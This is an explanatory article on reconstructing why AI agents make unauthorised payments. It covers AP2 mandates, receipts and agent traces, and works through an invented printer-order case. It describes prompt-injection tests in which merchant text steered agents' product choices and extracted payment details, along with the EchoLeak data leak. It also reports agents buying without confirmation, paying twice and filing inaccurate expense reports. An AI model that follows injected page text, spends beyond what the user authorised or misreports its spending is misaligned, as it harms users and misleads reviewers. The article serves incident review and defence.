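# Reconstructing why an AI agent made a payment: decisions, tool calls and payment records in post-incident review

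## How an agent comes to make a payment, and what a reviewer must find out

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can use tools as well as write text. Agents now search shops, place orders, issue refunds and buy data on people's behalf. Sometimes an agent makes a payment that the person did not permit. It may buy the wrong product, pay more than the listed price, or pay the same bill twice. A post-incident review must then work out what the agent did and why, using two sets of records that different companies keep for different purposes. Merchants, processors and banks record the payment, and the company that runs the agent records, in varying detail, the steps that led to it.

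Ordinary shoppers are only now gaining access to payments of this kind. On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for Pro subscribers in the United States, which lets its agents pay by card. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, many of whom already use it to decide what to buy.

### From model to action

A language model cannot open a web page or charge a card by itself. *How tool use works*, in Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, explains that the model outputs a structured request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and its arguments. Other code runs the operation, and the result is added to the conversation. The software around the model, called the scaffold or harness, assembles the model's input, runs the tool calls and keeps the agent's memory. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent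 Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) argue that a model without this layer is not an agent, because it lacks at minimum a memory that lasts between calls and tools to act with.

Suppose the user wants a pair of shoes. The scaffold gathers the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, any saved memories and the conversation so far, and sends them to the model as the context. The model returns a tool call, perhaps to search a shop's catalogue. The scaffold checks the call against its permission rules, runs it, adds the search results to the context and calls the model again. The model may next return a call to open a product page, and later one to submit the order. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer instead of a tool call, or when the scaffold stops it. A trace is a time-ordered record of all these inputs, outputs, calls and results.

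The model works from the context, and the scaffold controls what the context contains. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists retrieval, memory selection, compression and summarisation among the functions of the component that manages the context. In the loop that *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes, the scaffold checks after each tool result whether the conversation has exceeded a set size and, if so, condenses it before the next turn. A spending limit that the user typed at the start may therefore be reduced to a few words in a summary, or be missing from the context, by the time the agent makes the payment.

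Even if a limit survives, it is still only text. Gertler and colleagues separate guidance that the model reads from rules that the system enforces, because a mandatory check needs code that runs whatever the model decides. Putting "Spend no more than $100" in the context makes an overspend less likely, while a payment tool that rejects any larger amount makes it impossible through that tool. A person's authorised intent, meaning everything they permitted the agent to do, usually includes limits that are stated only in words.

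### From instruction to settlement

*ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a purchase works in ChatGPT Wallet. The user registers a card once. When the agent has prepared an order, the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, and approves with a fingerprint, a face scan or a similar check. The payment network then issues a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, and the charge goes to the real card. Neither the agent nor the merchant receives the real card number. The approval step also creates a record of the purchase that the user authorised, according to Newsroom America's summary of the announcement, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026).

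From there the order follows the ordinary route of a card payment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How the Credit Card Competition Act of 2023 Could Affect Consumers* (2023), the merchant's payment gateway sends the transaction to a processor, which forwards it to the merchant's bank (the acquiring bank) and to the card network. The network then routes a request for authorisation onward. The request ends at the customer's bank (the issuing bank), and an approval or refusal travels back to the merchant. The U.S. Treasury's *How CAS Works*, which describes the government's own card processing, treats clearing and settlement as a separate, later stage. According to the Philadelphia Fed (2013), the payment is complete when the seller's bank account is credited with the purchase amount and the buyer's account is debited the same amount.

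Every ChatGPT Wallet purchase currently needs the user's approval, but OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). The *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, or AP2, a specification that Google announced, already supports both approval of each purchase and delegation. If the user is present, they see the finished basket and approve it. If the user will be absent, they approve a set of constraints beforehand, and the agent assembles a basket within them and signs for it, so no person looks at the basket before the money moves. These approvals take the form of mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy or pay. Merchants and processors answer each mandate with a receipt, a signed record of whether they accepted or rejected it.

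The parties to such a purchase see very different parts of it:

| Party | What it normally sees | What it normally lacks |
|---|---|---|
| User | The instruction; the basket and total, if the purchase needs approval; later the card statement | The agent's context and tool calls, unless the provider displays them |
| Agent provider | The instruction, the context, the tool calls and their results, so far as it keeps them | The real card number, where the wallet uses tokens; the banks' own records |
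| Merchant | The basket, the prices, the delivery details and, under AP2, the mandate for the basket | The user's conversation with the agent |
| Payment processor and acquiring bank | The merchant, the amount, the payment credential and, under AP2, the payment mandate | The conversation |
| Card network | The authorisation request and the token it issued; under AP2, sometimes the payment mandate | The conversation |
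| Issuing bank | The cardholder, the merchant, the amount and its own decision to approve | The conversation and, usually, the contents of the basket |

To protect privacy, AP2 limits what some parties can see by requiring the agent to present only the parts of the user's constraints that each check needs. The specification does not cover how the agent works out what the user wants. Of the parties in the table, only the agent provider could hold both the user's words and a record of how the agent turned them into a basket.

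### An invented case: the printer order

An invented case will serve as a test for each kind of evidence. A user whose printer has broken asks an agent for a replacement that costs at most $250 delivered, with no subscription. Later, the merchant charges the user's card $318, of which $229 is for a printer and $89 is for an ink plan. The signed mandate for the purchase allows up to $350 for "printers and printing supplies", and every payment check passes.

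The order breaks the instruction because it costs $68 more than the ceiling and includes an ink plan, although the user had ruled out subscriptions. The printer alone would have been within the ceiling. The order does comply with the mandate, because $318 is under the $350 limit and ink is a printing supply.

This charge could have come about in many ways. The scaffold might have dropped the user's limits from a summary. The shop's page might have added the plan to the basket by default, or described it in words that did not suggest a subscription. The model might also have chosen the plan even though the limits were in its context. The facts given so far do not make any of these explanations more likely than the others.

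### Four questions

A reviewer of the printer order has four things to establish:

- What happened: which tool calls the scaffold ran, what the merchant sold, and what amount left which account.
- Whether the user had authorised it, by the mandate and by the instruction.
- What information the action rested on, which means the contents of the context when the model issued the call that placed the order.
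- Why the agent, given that information, chose this action over another.

Reviews often treat the answer to one of these questions as the answer to another. Most often, they take a valid authorisation as proof of a correct purchase. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines an agent with a $5,000 holiday budget that books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that removes the checked bags. Every payment is authorised, and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered. Wagman points out that a signature can prove what the user authorised, but not that the agent interpreted the user's preferences correctly. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, likewise complains that exact tracking of the spending does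 not help when the agent buys something the user did not approve.

The authorised intent can be hard to determine. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that people working alongside a web agent stepped in when it ignored requirements they had stated, such as shoes "under $100". They also said they often left a preference unstated, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent about to choose the wrong one. A reviewer has a fixed standard for judging the payment only if the user stated the requirement beforehand. The printer case deliberately includes such a standard, since the user stated both limits.

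An agent can also make different choices from the same information, as two test runs in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) show. Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers through the payment app Venmo. The testers made the first payment return an error even though it had gone through. In one run the agent looked up its past payments, found the $200 there and moved on to the other seven people. In another it sent the money again before checking. The error was the same in both runs, and it would have looked the same if the payment had really failed. With a full record of what the agent had been told, a reviewer could explain why a second payment seemed reasonable, but not why the agent checked first in only one of the runs.

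Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors come from training and design, including the developer's standing instructions and the scaffold. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent came across, such as a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are the agent's own mistakes in handling these, such as misreading a request. Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but the other two groups give rise to them. "The model misunderstood the ink plan" would therefore be an incomplete finding if the shop's page had described the plan misleadingly.

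In a 2025 case, it was clear what an agent had bought and that it lacked permission, but not why it had gone ahead without asking. The Washington Post's Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's agent Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". Operator bought a carton and had it sent to his door, according to his column, which the AI Incident Database carries. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, but in the statement that the NZ Herald reprinted, the company said it was still examining why the agent occasionally failed to ask for confirmation.

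### Kinds of divergence

The egg purchase shows one kind of divergence, in which the agent buys something when the user asked only for a search. The other kinds are buying the wrong item, paying the wrong amount, paying the wrong payee, paying twice and accepting unwanted terms. One order can combine several of these. The printer order, for example, had both a wrong amount and unwanted terms.

The best counts of payment faults come from *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026), which gave 12 models 80 purchasing tasks each, with simulated sellers and tiny but real payments. It compared the settled charges with the sellers' quotes, the deliveries and the agents' expense reports. Of 960 runs, 175 failed. The main fault was duplicate payment in 55 of the failures and a price above the listed one in another 55. Expired quotes and unapproved sellers accounted for ten. When a seller asked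 for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, the agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Results varied widely by model, with Claude Opus 5.5 refusing all nine such requests it received and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paying all nine. Because the sellers set traps and each model attempted each task only once, the figures do not give the error rate in ordinary shopping. Chen, Hsieh and Fu also work for BlockRun, the company that operates the gateway through which they ran the models. Still, a reviewer could detect the most common faults in the test by comparing receipts with price lists, without seeing the model's reasoning.

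Other wrong amounts are harder to spot because each step looks sound. In one task of *Bank-World* (2026), a set of simulated banking jobs, the agent had to credit a customer for two merchant returns. All four models tested charged the processing fees twice, in 27 of 32 attempts, by subtracting them from the credits and then charging them separately. In 23 of those attempts, the customer ended up $344.20 short. A reviewer has to add the reduced credit and the separate fee together to find the mistake, because neither is an error by itself.

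A payment to the wrong payee can also pass every technical check. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, explains that agents often find a service through descriptions that its operator publishes and nobody authenticates. An agent can then make a valid payment to a malicious or nonexistent service. Duplicate payments can go unnoticed too. In the Venmo test, the automatic grader checked who had received money and that each payment was $200, so the extra $200 did not count against the run.

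### Grades of evidence

Since the same payment can look correct in one record and wrong in another, a reviewer needs some way to weigh the records. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of research on trading agents, borrow one from auditing. They rank evidence by where it comes from, how well observation or testing supports it, and whether anyone could have altered it. Their five grades carry over to purchases with little change. From weakest to strongest they are:

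1. The agent's own account: its stated reasons and its stated confidence.
2. Internal records: logs of orders, tool calls and memory.
3. Re-performance: running the decision again, on the same inputs or on altered ones.
4. Model inspection: measurements taken from inside the model.
5. External confirmation: records that outside parties hold, which for a purchase means the merchant, the processor, the network and the banks.

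Ren and colleagues call an agent's reasoning "a claim to test, not a record". The purchasing test by Chen and colleagues is a modest example, since the main fault in ten of the failed runs was an incorrect expense report, the agent's own statement of what it had spent. If the agent can rewrite a log afterwards, Ren and colleagues treat the log as self-report, the lowest grade of record, whatever its format and however detailed it is.

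They also propose testing the records as a whole by asking whether a reviewer could reconstruct a single decision from them alone. The records would have to show the information that went into the decision, the material the agent looked up, the tools it called, what it produced and any human intervention. None of the trading studies they examined recorded all of this, though they describe their coding of the studies as provisional.

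The grades measure how independent a record is from the agent, and a highly independent record may be irrelevant to the reviewer's question. The issuing bank's entry for $318 has the top grade and establishes how much the user paid. But the entry would be the same whether the scaffold had lost the user's limits, the shop had quietly added the plan to the basket, or the model had disregarded a plain instruction. To tell these apart, the reviewer has to use lower-grade evidence, namely logs that the agent's own provider keeps and tests that may not give the same result twice.

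## What payment mandates and receipts prove, and what they leave open

A reviewer can check AP2's mandates and receipts without any log from the agent's provider.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026 and added, among other things, purchases completed in the user's absence, according to *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the protocol. Google is transferring ownership of AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards (*We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). The protocol's documentation still described version 0.2 in late August 2026.

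### The five roles

The *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles:

- The shopping agent finds products, fills the basket and carries out the purchase.
- The merchant supplies the basket and its prices, signs them and completes the order.
- The credential provider, for example a digital wallet, checks that the agent may use a payment method and issues a credential limited to this purchase.
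- The merchant payment processor checks that the credential covers this basket and processes the payment.
- The trusted surface is the screen on which the user reads a mandate and approves it.

One company may fill several roles. Whoever fills a role must run its checks in deterministic code, even if a language model handles the role's messages. The trusted surface must not use a language model at all.

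### Mandates, hashes and keys

The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket. The Payment Mandate shows the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network that the agent may pay for it. Each has an open form, which sets limits on a purchase the agent has not yet found, and a closed form, which authorises one finished basket or one exact payment.

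AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines ten standard limits. An open Checkout Mandate can restrict the merchants and items. An open Payment Mandate can restrict the payee, payment method, payment service, amount, total budget, date and number of repeat payments. It can also tie the payment to one open Checkout Mandate.

AP2's limit on items lists acceptable products with a quantity, and the basket must match the list with nothing left over. A mandate for one printer from a list of acceptable models would have stopped the printer order, because the basket also held an ink plan. The mandate in the printer case is looser and covers a category, "printers and printing supplies". AP2 has no standard limit for categories, so this mandate would need an extension, which the protocol lets developers define. AP2 also has no standard limit for "no subscription".

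Hashes tie the records together. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data, and changing even one character of the data gives a different fingerprint. In the printer order the links would run as follows:

1. The merchant signs a checkout that lists the printer at $229, the ink plan at $89 and a total of $318.
2. The closed Checkout Mandate contains the signed checkout and its hash.
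3. The closed Payment Mandate contains the same hash, along with the payee, the card and the amount of 31,800 cents.
4. The merchant's Checkout Receipt contains the hash of the closed Checkout Mandate, and the processor's Payment Receipt contains the hash of the closed Payment Mandate.

Moving the payment to a different basket or changing the total afterwards would break a link. The Payment Mandate contains the basket's fingerprint but not its contents, so a processor can check the link without learning what the user bought.

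Each receipt records who issued it and when, which mandate it responds to, and whether the issuer accepted that mandate. A successful Checkout Receipt may also include an order number. A Payment Receipt includes a payment number and may include confirmation numbers from the processor and the card network. If the issuer refused the mandate, the receipt includes an error code. A refusal followed by an acceptance shows a reviewer that the agent tried more than once. Two acceptances for one task may be the first sign of a double payment.

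When the user is away, the agent signs the closed mandates itself with a private key. The open mandates contain the matching public key, so a thief who copied an open mandate could not use it without the private key. Each closed mandate also contains a hash of the open one it relies on. AP2 suggests placing the private key behind a tool, so that ordinary code can check a closed mandate before signing it. The agent's signature then shows only that the right software approved the basket.

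### Approval on screen and approval in advance

If the user is present, the trusted surface displays both closed mandates for approval. A user who approved the printer order this way would have had the ink plan and the $318 total on the screen. The mandates would then be good evidence that the user accepted the plan and the price, although a user may approve a basket without reading it.

The mandate in the printer case is open because it sets only a ceiling and a category, which the user approved in advance. It does not show that the user saw an ink plan. If the merchant is unsure whether the basket meets the limits, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the final purchase.

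How much a "user-signed" mandate proves also depends on whose key signed it. AP2 allows a separate issuer, such as a bank, to vouch for the trusted surface. It also allows the agent's provider to run the trusted surface and sign with its own key once the user has agreed. In that case, the provider must prevent the agent from accessing the key, but a reviewer still relies on the provider for proof of the user's consent, and the provider may have an interest in the outcome.

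### Verification in a dispute

The specification requires five checks before anyone uses the records as evidence in a dispute.

| Check | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|
| Verify the Checkout Mandate by the merchant's rules | An authorised key signed for this basket, and the basket met any limits in the open mandate |
| Compute the hash of the signed checkout afresh | The basket in evidence is the one that the mandate covers |
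| Compare the Checkout Receipt with the closed Checkout Mandate | The merchant's answer refers to this mandate |
| Verify the Payment Mandate by the processor's rules, using the hash from the Checkout Mandate | The payment was for this basket |
| Compare the Payment Receipt with the closed Payment Mandate | The processor's answer refers to this payment |

Once all five checks pass, the mandates count under the specification as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". For the printer order, the reviewer would know that the merchant offered these two items at these prices, that the agent's key approved them, that the total was within the signed limit, and that both the merchant and the processor accepted. The merchant could not later claim to have sold only the printer, and the user could not deny that someone had used the trusted surface to approve the $350 limit.

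Even these findings hold only if the key's owner made the signature and the trusted surface displayed what it signed. A valid signature proves only that someone used the key, and Aviv and colleagues treat the second condition as a requirement that a deployment can fail to meet. They list 48 threats to AP2, seven of which concern accountability. For example, the signed records of a marketplace sale may name the marketplace but not the seller who set the terms. Privacy rules may also require a company to delete a mandate before a dispute begins. The researchers had no complete public deployment of AP2 to study, so they tested the most serious threats on a system they had built. How often such failures occur in practice is unknown.

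The specification also leaves open how long the parties must keep the records and how a reviewer obtains them. Only the agent and the merchant are expected to hold the Checkout Mandate. A reviewer who gets only the Payment Mandate from a processor can prove that the user paid this merchant $318, but not that $89 was for ink. Neither mandate has a standard field that points to the agent's trace, so the reviewer has to match the mandates to the trace separately.

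### Records in other payment schemes

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol divides the work differently, with one specification for checkout and another for delegated payment. Both were first published in September 2025, according to the protocol's *Changelog* (2025). An integration guide by the Legal Context Protocol, a separate project, notes that Agentic Commerce Protocol checkout sessions can carry links to a merchant's terms and accept extra fields of any kind. A developer could use such a field to point to the agent's log, but this would help a reviewer only if someone had filled it in.

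Mastercard's framework, Verifiable Intent, is closer to AP2. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes the two as complementary: AP2 standardises how users define and communicate consent, and Verifiable Intent standardises how that consent serves as evidence. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO Alliance payments group that is drafting a common specification from Google's and Mastercard's contributions.

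AP2 includes a sample in which an absent user's agent pays through x402, Coinbase's protocol for cryptocurrency payments, so AP2's mandates can accompany a payment that never passes through a card network. Aviv and colleagues cite a comparison by Hu and Rong, who found no protocol that fully secures both the authorisation of a payment and accountability for its settlement. A reviewer will also not find the agent's reasons for paying in the mandates, because of how the mandates are structured.

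### One receipt, many histories

AP2 does not regulate how the agent works out what the user wants before drafting the mandates. The mandates have no standard fields for the user's own words, the pages the agent read or the products it rejected. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) describes an earlier design with an Intent Mandate, in which the user signs a goal written in free text, such as a particular shoe in a particular size. Version 0.2 defines only the Checkout and Payment Mandates. AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it believes it should buy before making a purchase in the user's absence. That statement would be very useful to a reviewer, but the standard mandate does not preserve it.

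Any of the following histories could therefore lie behind the printer order.

- The model misreads the request. It takes $250 as the limit for the printer alone and allows $100 more for ink. It assumes that "no subscription" refers to contracts with a minimum term, and this plan can be cancelled at any time.
- The agent's memory is out of date. A note from last year, when the user was equipping an office, allows $350 and welcomes an ink plan. The scaffold adds the note to the context, and the model follows it instead of the new message.
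- A merchant's page persuades the model. Before drafting the mandate, the agent reads that the printer works properly only with the plan and that buyers should allow $350 in all.
- The conversion code is faulty. The model notes both limits correctly, but the code that turns them into a mandate adds $100 for delivery, which the user's ceiling already included. It drops the ban on subscriptions because it has no field for one. A later step works from the mandate alone and accepts the shop's bundle.
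- The user raised the budget and forgot. Ten minutes after the first message, the user wrote that $350 was fine and that an ink plan might be handy.

In each of these histories, the user then approves a $350 ceiling on the trusted surface, the merchant signs the same basket, and the processor charges $318. The mandates and receipts would differ only in their timestamps, random values and signatures. All five dispute checks would pass each time, but the remedies would be very different. The provider would have to correct a memory in one case and a line of code in another. In another, the merchant might be held responsible for its page. If the user had forgotten a change, the payment would have matched the authorised intent after all.

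Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds between two explanations, makes the point exact. For two histories A and B and a receipt R:

P(A | R) / P(B | R) = [P(R | A) / P(R | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The last fraction is the odds before anyone looks at the receipt. If both histories are equally likely to produce the same receipt, the preceding fraction equals one and the receipt doesn't change the odds. In practice, that fraction may differ slightly from one. A fault in code tends to produce round, regular errors, so a fixed allowance is a little more likely than a misreading to produce a gap of exactly $100. But the reviewer can see that gap only by comparing the mandate with the user's original message, which the receipt does not contain.

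The records do rule out a merchant changing the basket after the agent had signed, a processor charging a different sum, and a thief attaching the payment to another order. They also help date the two decisions a reviewer has to explain. The $250 limit disappeared before the user approved the open mandate, because that mandate already had the $350 ceiling. The agent chose the ink plan later, when it approved the basket.

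All of these histories are plausible. A conversion fault could start from AP2's documentation, which defines the amount limit as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 as its example. A developer who meant a hundred dollars and copied that format would set a limit of about one dollar. That error would be noticeable as soon as a payment was refused, but an error that sets the limit too high causes no refusals, so nobody has a reason to look for it until the user complains.

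### Tests of persuasive merchant text

Of the possible explanations for a payment, researchers have most thoroughly tested the one in which text on a page led the agent to make it. They call this technique prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it in order to change what the agent does.

*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) reports the first such test of an agent built on AP2. Four agents running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash handled a request for outdoor basketball shoes. The target product never ranked first in ten trials with ordinary product descriptions. When a description contained hidden instructions, the product ranked first in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request. In another ten trials, a malicious user tried to obtain other customers' data and succeeded twice. The mandates stayed valid throughout.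 The test shows that the attack is possible, but a single task and ten trials per condition give only a rough idea of how often it works.

Louck and colleagues ran a larger test on the sample shopping agent that comes with version 0.2, in the mode where the user is present. They left the agent's code unchanged and wrote text that a dishonest merchant might put in a listing.

| What the merchant's text aimed at | Trials | Success rate |
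|---|---|---|
| Another user's payment details | 50 | 90% |
| The basket's contents, price or payee | 50 | 56% |
| The choice between two products on display | 90 | 73.3% |

The researchers had refined their wording over several rounds against an undefended agent, during which the success rate for payment details rose from 32% to 90%. The figures therefore show how often a persistent attacker succeeds, rather than what to expect from an average shop. They also come from small, cheap models. Attempts on payment details and the basket used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and attempts on the choice of product used its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

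The attack on the choice of product matters most to a reviewer because it contained no instruction. The text made a claim about the products, such as whether the cheaper one was still available, and the agent drew its own conclusion and recommended the more expensive one. Louck and colleagues then ran 68 baskets steered this way through checks that compare a signed basket with the merchant's listing. The checks rejected none, because each basket held a real product at its displayed price, as it would have if the user had preferred that product. The result illustrates the argument from many histories, since the signed records contained no evidence of steering that these checks could detect.

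Limits in the mandate do stop cruder manipulation. Louck and colleagues tested outcomes from 27 models against the limits that AP2's other sample agent, the one for absent users, puts in its mandates. A list of allowed payees stopped all 634 payments that the text had redirected, and a ceiling at the requested price stopped all 534 inflated ones. The ceiling let through all 597 baskets with an added item, because the total had not changed. In the printer case, the added item did raise the total, and a $250 ceiling would have stopped the order, but the $350 ceiling did not.

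The persuasive page is a much more plausible explanation with some models than with others. Claims about the products swayed seventeen Google models in 23% to 73% of trials, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 41%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in only 1%. Instead of accepting the claim, Claude Opus 5 often asked the merchant whether the cheaper product was available. A reviewer would therefore want to know which model handled the purchase, but the standard mandate has no field for that.

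A record of the text the model received would be incomplete without its source, because the source also affects whether the model follows the text. Google's consumer assistant rejected a claim in all eight trials when the user pasted it into the chat. When the assistant fetched a web page containing the same claim, it followed the claim in all twelve trials. It never recommended the more expensive product when the page made no claim.

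A wrong payment can also have more than one cause. In a demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, a user asks an agent to buy a camera for at most $50. Someone has already loosened the written instructions of the component that compares draft mandates with the user's request. The merchant's page suggests that buyers may need some room above their budget, and the conversion code copies a range of $50 to $80 from the merchant's quote into the draft mandate. The user approves the mandate, the merchant charges $80, and all the signatures are valid. A reviewer who stopped after finding the merchant's page would miss the loosened instructions. Under the original instructions, the component should have raised an alarm.

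### The protocol's reply

AP2's stated principle is "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action", meaning that a payment should rest on signed proof of what the user approved, not on an interpretation of what a model produced. Its designers do not promise an explanation of the model's behavior. They assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and they treat every agent as a potential attacker. If a merchant's page misleads the agent, the limits in the mandate are supposed to cap the damage.

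This division of labour is sensible for a payment system, because a merchant cannot examine a model's reasoning at the checkout but can compare $318 with $350. Kaushik expects fraud teams, people handling disputes and regulators to ask similar questions about what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. They can answer all three from signed mandates.

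The weak point of a mandate is that the agent drafts its limits, even though AP2 treats that agent as a potential attacker. The main safeguard is the user's approval on the trusted surface. In the printer case, the user approved a limit that was off by $100. The mandate would still have stopped the agent from spending $500, but the later checks could only enforce the wrong limit. In their security requirements, Aviv and colleagues expect merchants and payment companies to enforce a mandate's limits, but do not assume that those limits reflect the user's intent.

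A mandate may also contain no limits. Louck and colleagues found that AP2's sample agent for purchases made with the user present puts no constraints in its mandates, and an empty list of constraints produces no violations. This is defensible while a person inspects every basket. If a developer built on the sample and later removed that inspection, the mandates would still pass verification without limiting the agent's purchases.

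### Proposals to record more

Several projects aim to make the record more complete. The American Arbitration Association, which runs dispute resolution services, launched the Legal Context Protocol with partners on 24 June 2026, according to a press release that Cejvan (2026) reposted as *AAA and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*. People who make a contract leave messages, drafts and signed copies, but the association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* warns that agents trading at scale may leave partial or inconsistent records, or none. According to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026), the protocol records the terms that a merchant offered and the agent accepted, and it halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them.

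What the Legal Context Protocol records will depend on how much of it a merchant adopts. The protocol's *The Standard* requires only that a service publish one file, with one compulsory field that points to its legal terms. Under the protocol's *Level 1*, the lowest level, an agent that finds the terms and goes ahead has consented to them, and no signature or hash is needed. A merchant could then replace the document after the sale, and the reviewer would have no hash to reveal the change. The American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* describes the stronger option of hashing the terms together with the payment.

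With that option in place, a reviewer of the printer order could prove whether the terms called the ink plan a subscription. If they did, the merchant could hardly be accused of hiding it there, though its product page might still have been misleading. If they did not, the model's mistake would look more excusable. The record would not show whether the agent opened the terms or, if it did, whether the user's ban on subscriptions was still in its context. Treating the purchase itself as consent makes the evidence slightly worse, because the agent would leave the same trace whether it read the terms or ignored them.

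EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, has published a draft framework for purchases by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would let the parties to a card payment look up what the consumer had authorised, information that merchants, card networks and issuing banks do not routinely exchange today. An issuing bank could then compare the $318 charge with the $350 limit. If the framework passed on only the signed limit, the bank would find nothing wrong with the charge.

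Proposals from security researchers would reveal more about the agent's reasons, although they are meant to prevent bad purchases. Louck and colleagues would have the agent save a snapshot of the listing when it displays the products, with each item's number, price and currency. They would also ask the user to confirm any purchase that costs more than the cheapest product meeting the request, unless the user has stated a budget. This rule flagged all 68 steered baskets. Of 24 legitimate requests for a more expensive product, it interrupted the 16 that gave no budget and none of the 8 that did. The snapshot is more useful to a reviewer because it would show whether a printer without an ink plan had been on offer.

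Aviv and colleagues propose labelling every piece of merchant text with its origin and keeping a dated version of each instruction the provider gives its agents. They would also have the trusted surface display the exact ceiling and refuse to sign one above the user's stated limit. For the printer order, the labels would show whether the $350 figure came from the user, a saved memory or the shop, which the receipt cannot show. However, the labels would be stored in the agent provider's systems, not in the mandate.

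## What the agent's logs record, and whether they can be trusted

A reviewer needs the trace kept by the agent's provider to work out which of the possible sequences of events led to the printer order. A trace of only the agent's actions would mostly repeat the receipt, so the trace is more useful the more it preserves of the information the agent acted on. The reviewer also has to find out whether anyone could have altered the trace or lost part of it, since the company that keeps it may be at fault.

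### What a trace has to contain

Ezell and colleagues list what an incident investigator needs: logs of everything that went into and came out of the agent, documentation of the system, and details of the tools. Ren and colleagues add the agent's saved memory and any human approvals. For the printer order, these records would answer different questions:

| Record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
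| The complete model input at each step | Whether the $250 limit and the ban on subscriptions were still in the context when the model placed the order |
| Model version and settings | Which model made the choice, and whether a reviewer can run it again |
| Retrieved text, with its source and time | How the shop's page described the ink plan |
| Memory reads and writes | Whether an old note supplied the $350 figure |
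| Tool names, arguments and results | Which order the agent submitted and how the shop replied |
| Approvals and overrides | What the user saw before agreeing to the $350 ceiling |
| Hand-offs to sub-agents | Whether a second agent received both limits or only a shortened task |

The complete model input is the hardest record to replace. Ezell and colleagues recommend logging the inputs and outputs of the model and of each part of the scaffold, so that an investigator can see how each part contributed. In the printer case, the user's message contains both limits when it reaches the scaffold. If the logged model input contains only one of them, the scaffold lost the other. An investigator cannot establish this from a log that keeps the user's message but not the complete model input.

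Even a complete record of the model's input leaves several explanations possible. Ezell and colleagues divide an agent's own mistakes into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. With both limits in its context, the model might have overlooked the ban on subscriptions, or noticed it but not recognised the ink plan as a subscription. It might also have recognised the conflict and bought the plan anyway, or chosen the printer alone and then submitted the wrong basket. Any of these mistakes could produce the same tool call. The reasoning text that some models return may help reviewers tell them apart, if it accurately describes how the model reached its decision.

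Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers also record the state of an agent's tools before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. If the agent had added only a printer but the cart also held the ink plan, that would suggest the shop's default settings had added the plan. Ordinary activity logs can miss such details. For example, a log made up of browser screenshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session.

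Companies that host models can update them without notice, so Ren and colleagues warn that the version a firm tested may not be the one it is running. A trace therefore needs to include the exact model version, along with settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. Ezell and colleagues also ask developers to keep a change log for the model and the scaffold, so an investigator can check whether a recent update introduced the fault.

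In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private data, a flaw known as EchoLeak. Ezell and colleagues tried to explain it from the public advisories, but could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would have needed the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and outputs, and the documentation of Microsoft's defences.

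### One call and its result

The basic unit of a trace is a tool call paired with its result. The invented entries below show the agent placing the printer order, in a simplified version of the format used by an assistant called OpenClaw.

```json
{
  "type": "toolCall",
  "id": "call_41",
  "name": "place_order",
  "arguments": {"checkout": "c-1093", "total_cents": 31800}
}
{
  "type": "toolResult",
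  "toolCallId": "call_41",
  "content": "Order accepted. Total charged: $318.00",
  "isError": false,
  "timestamp": "2026-11-20T14:03:22Z"
}
```

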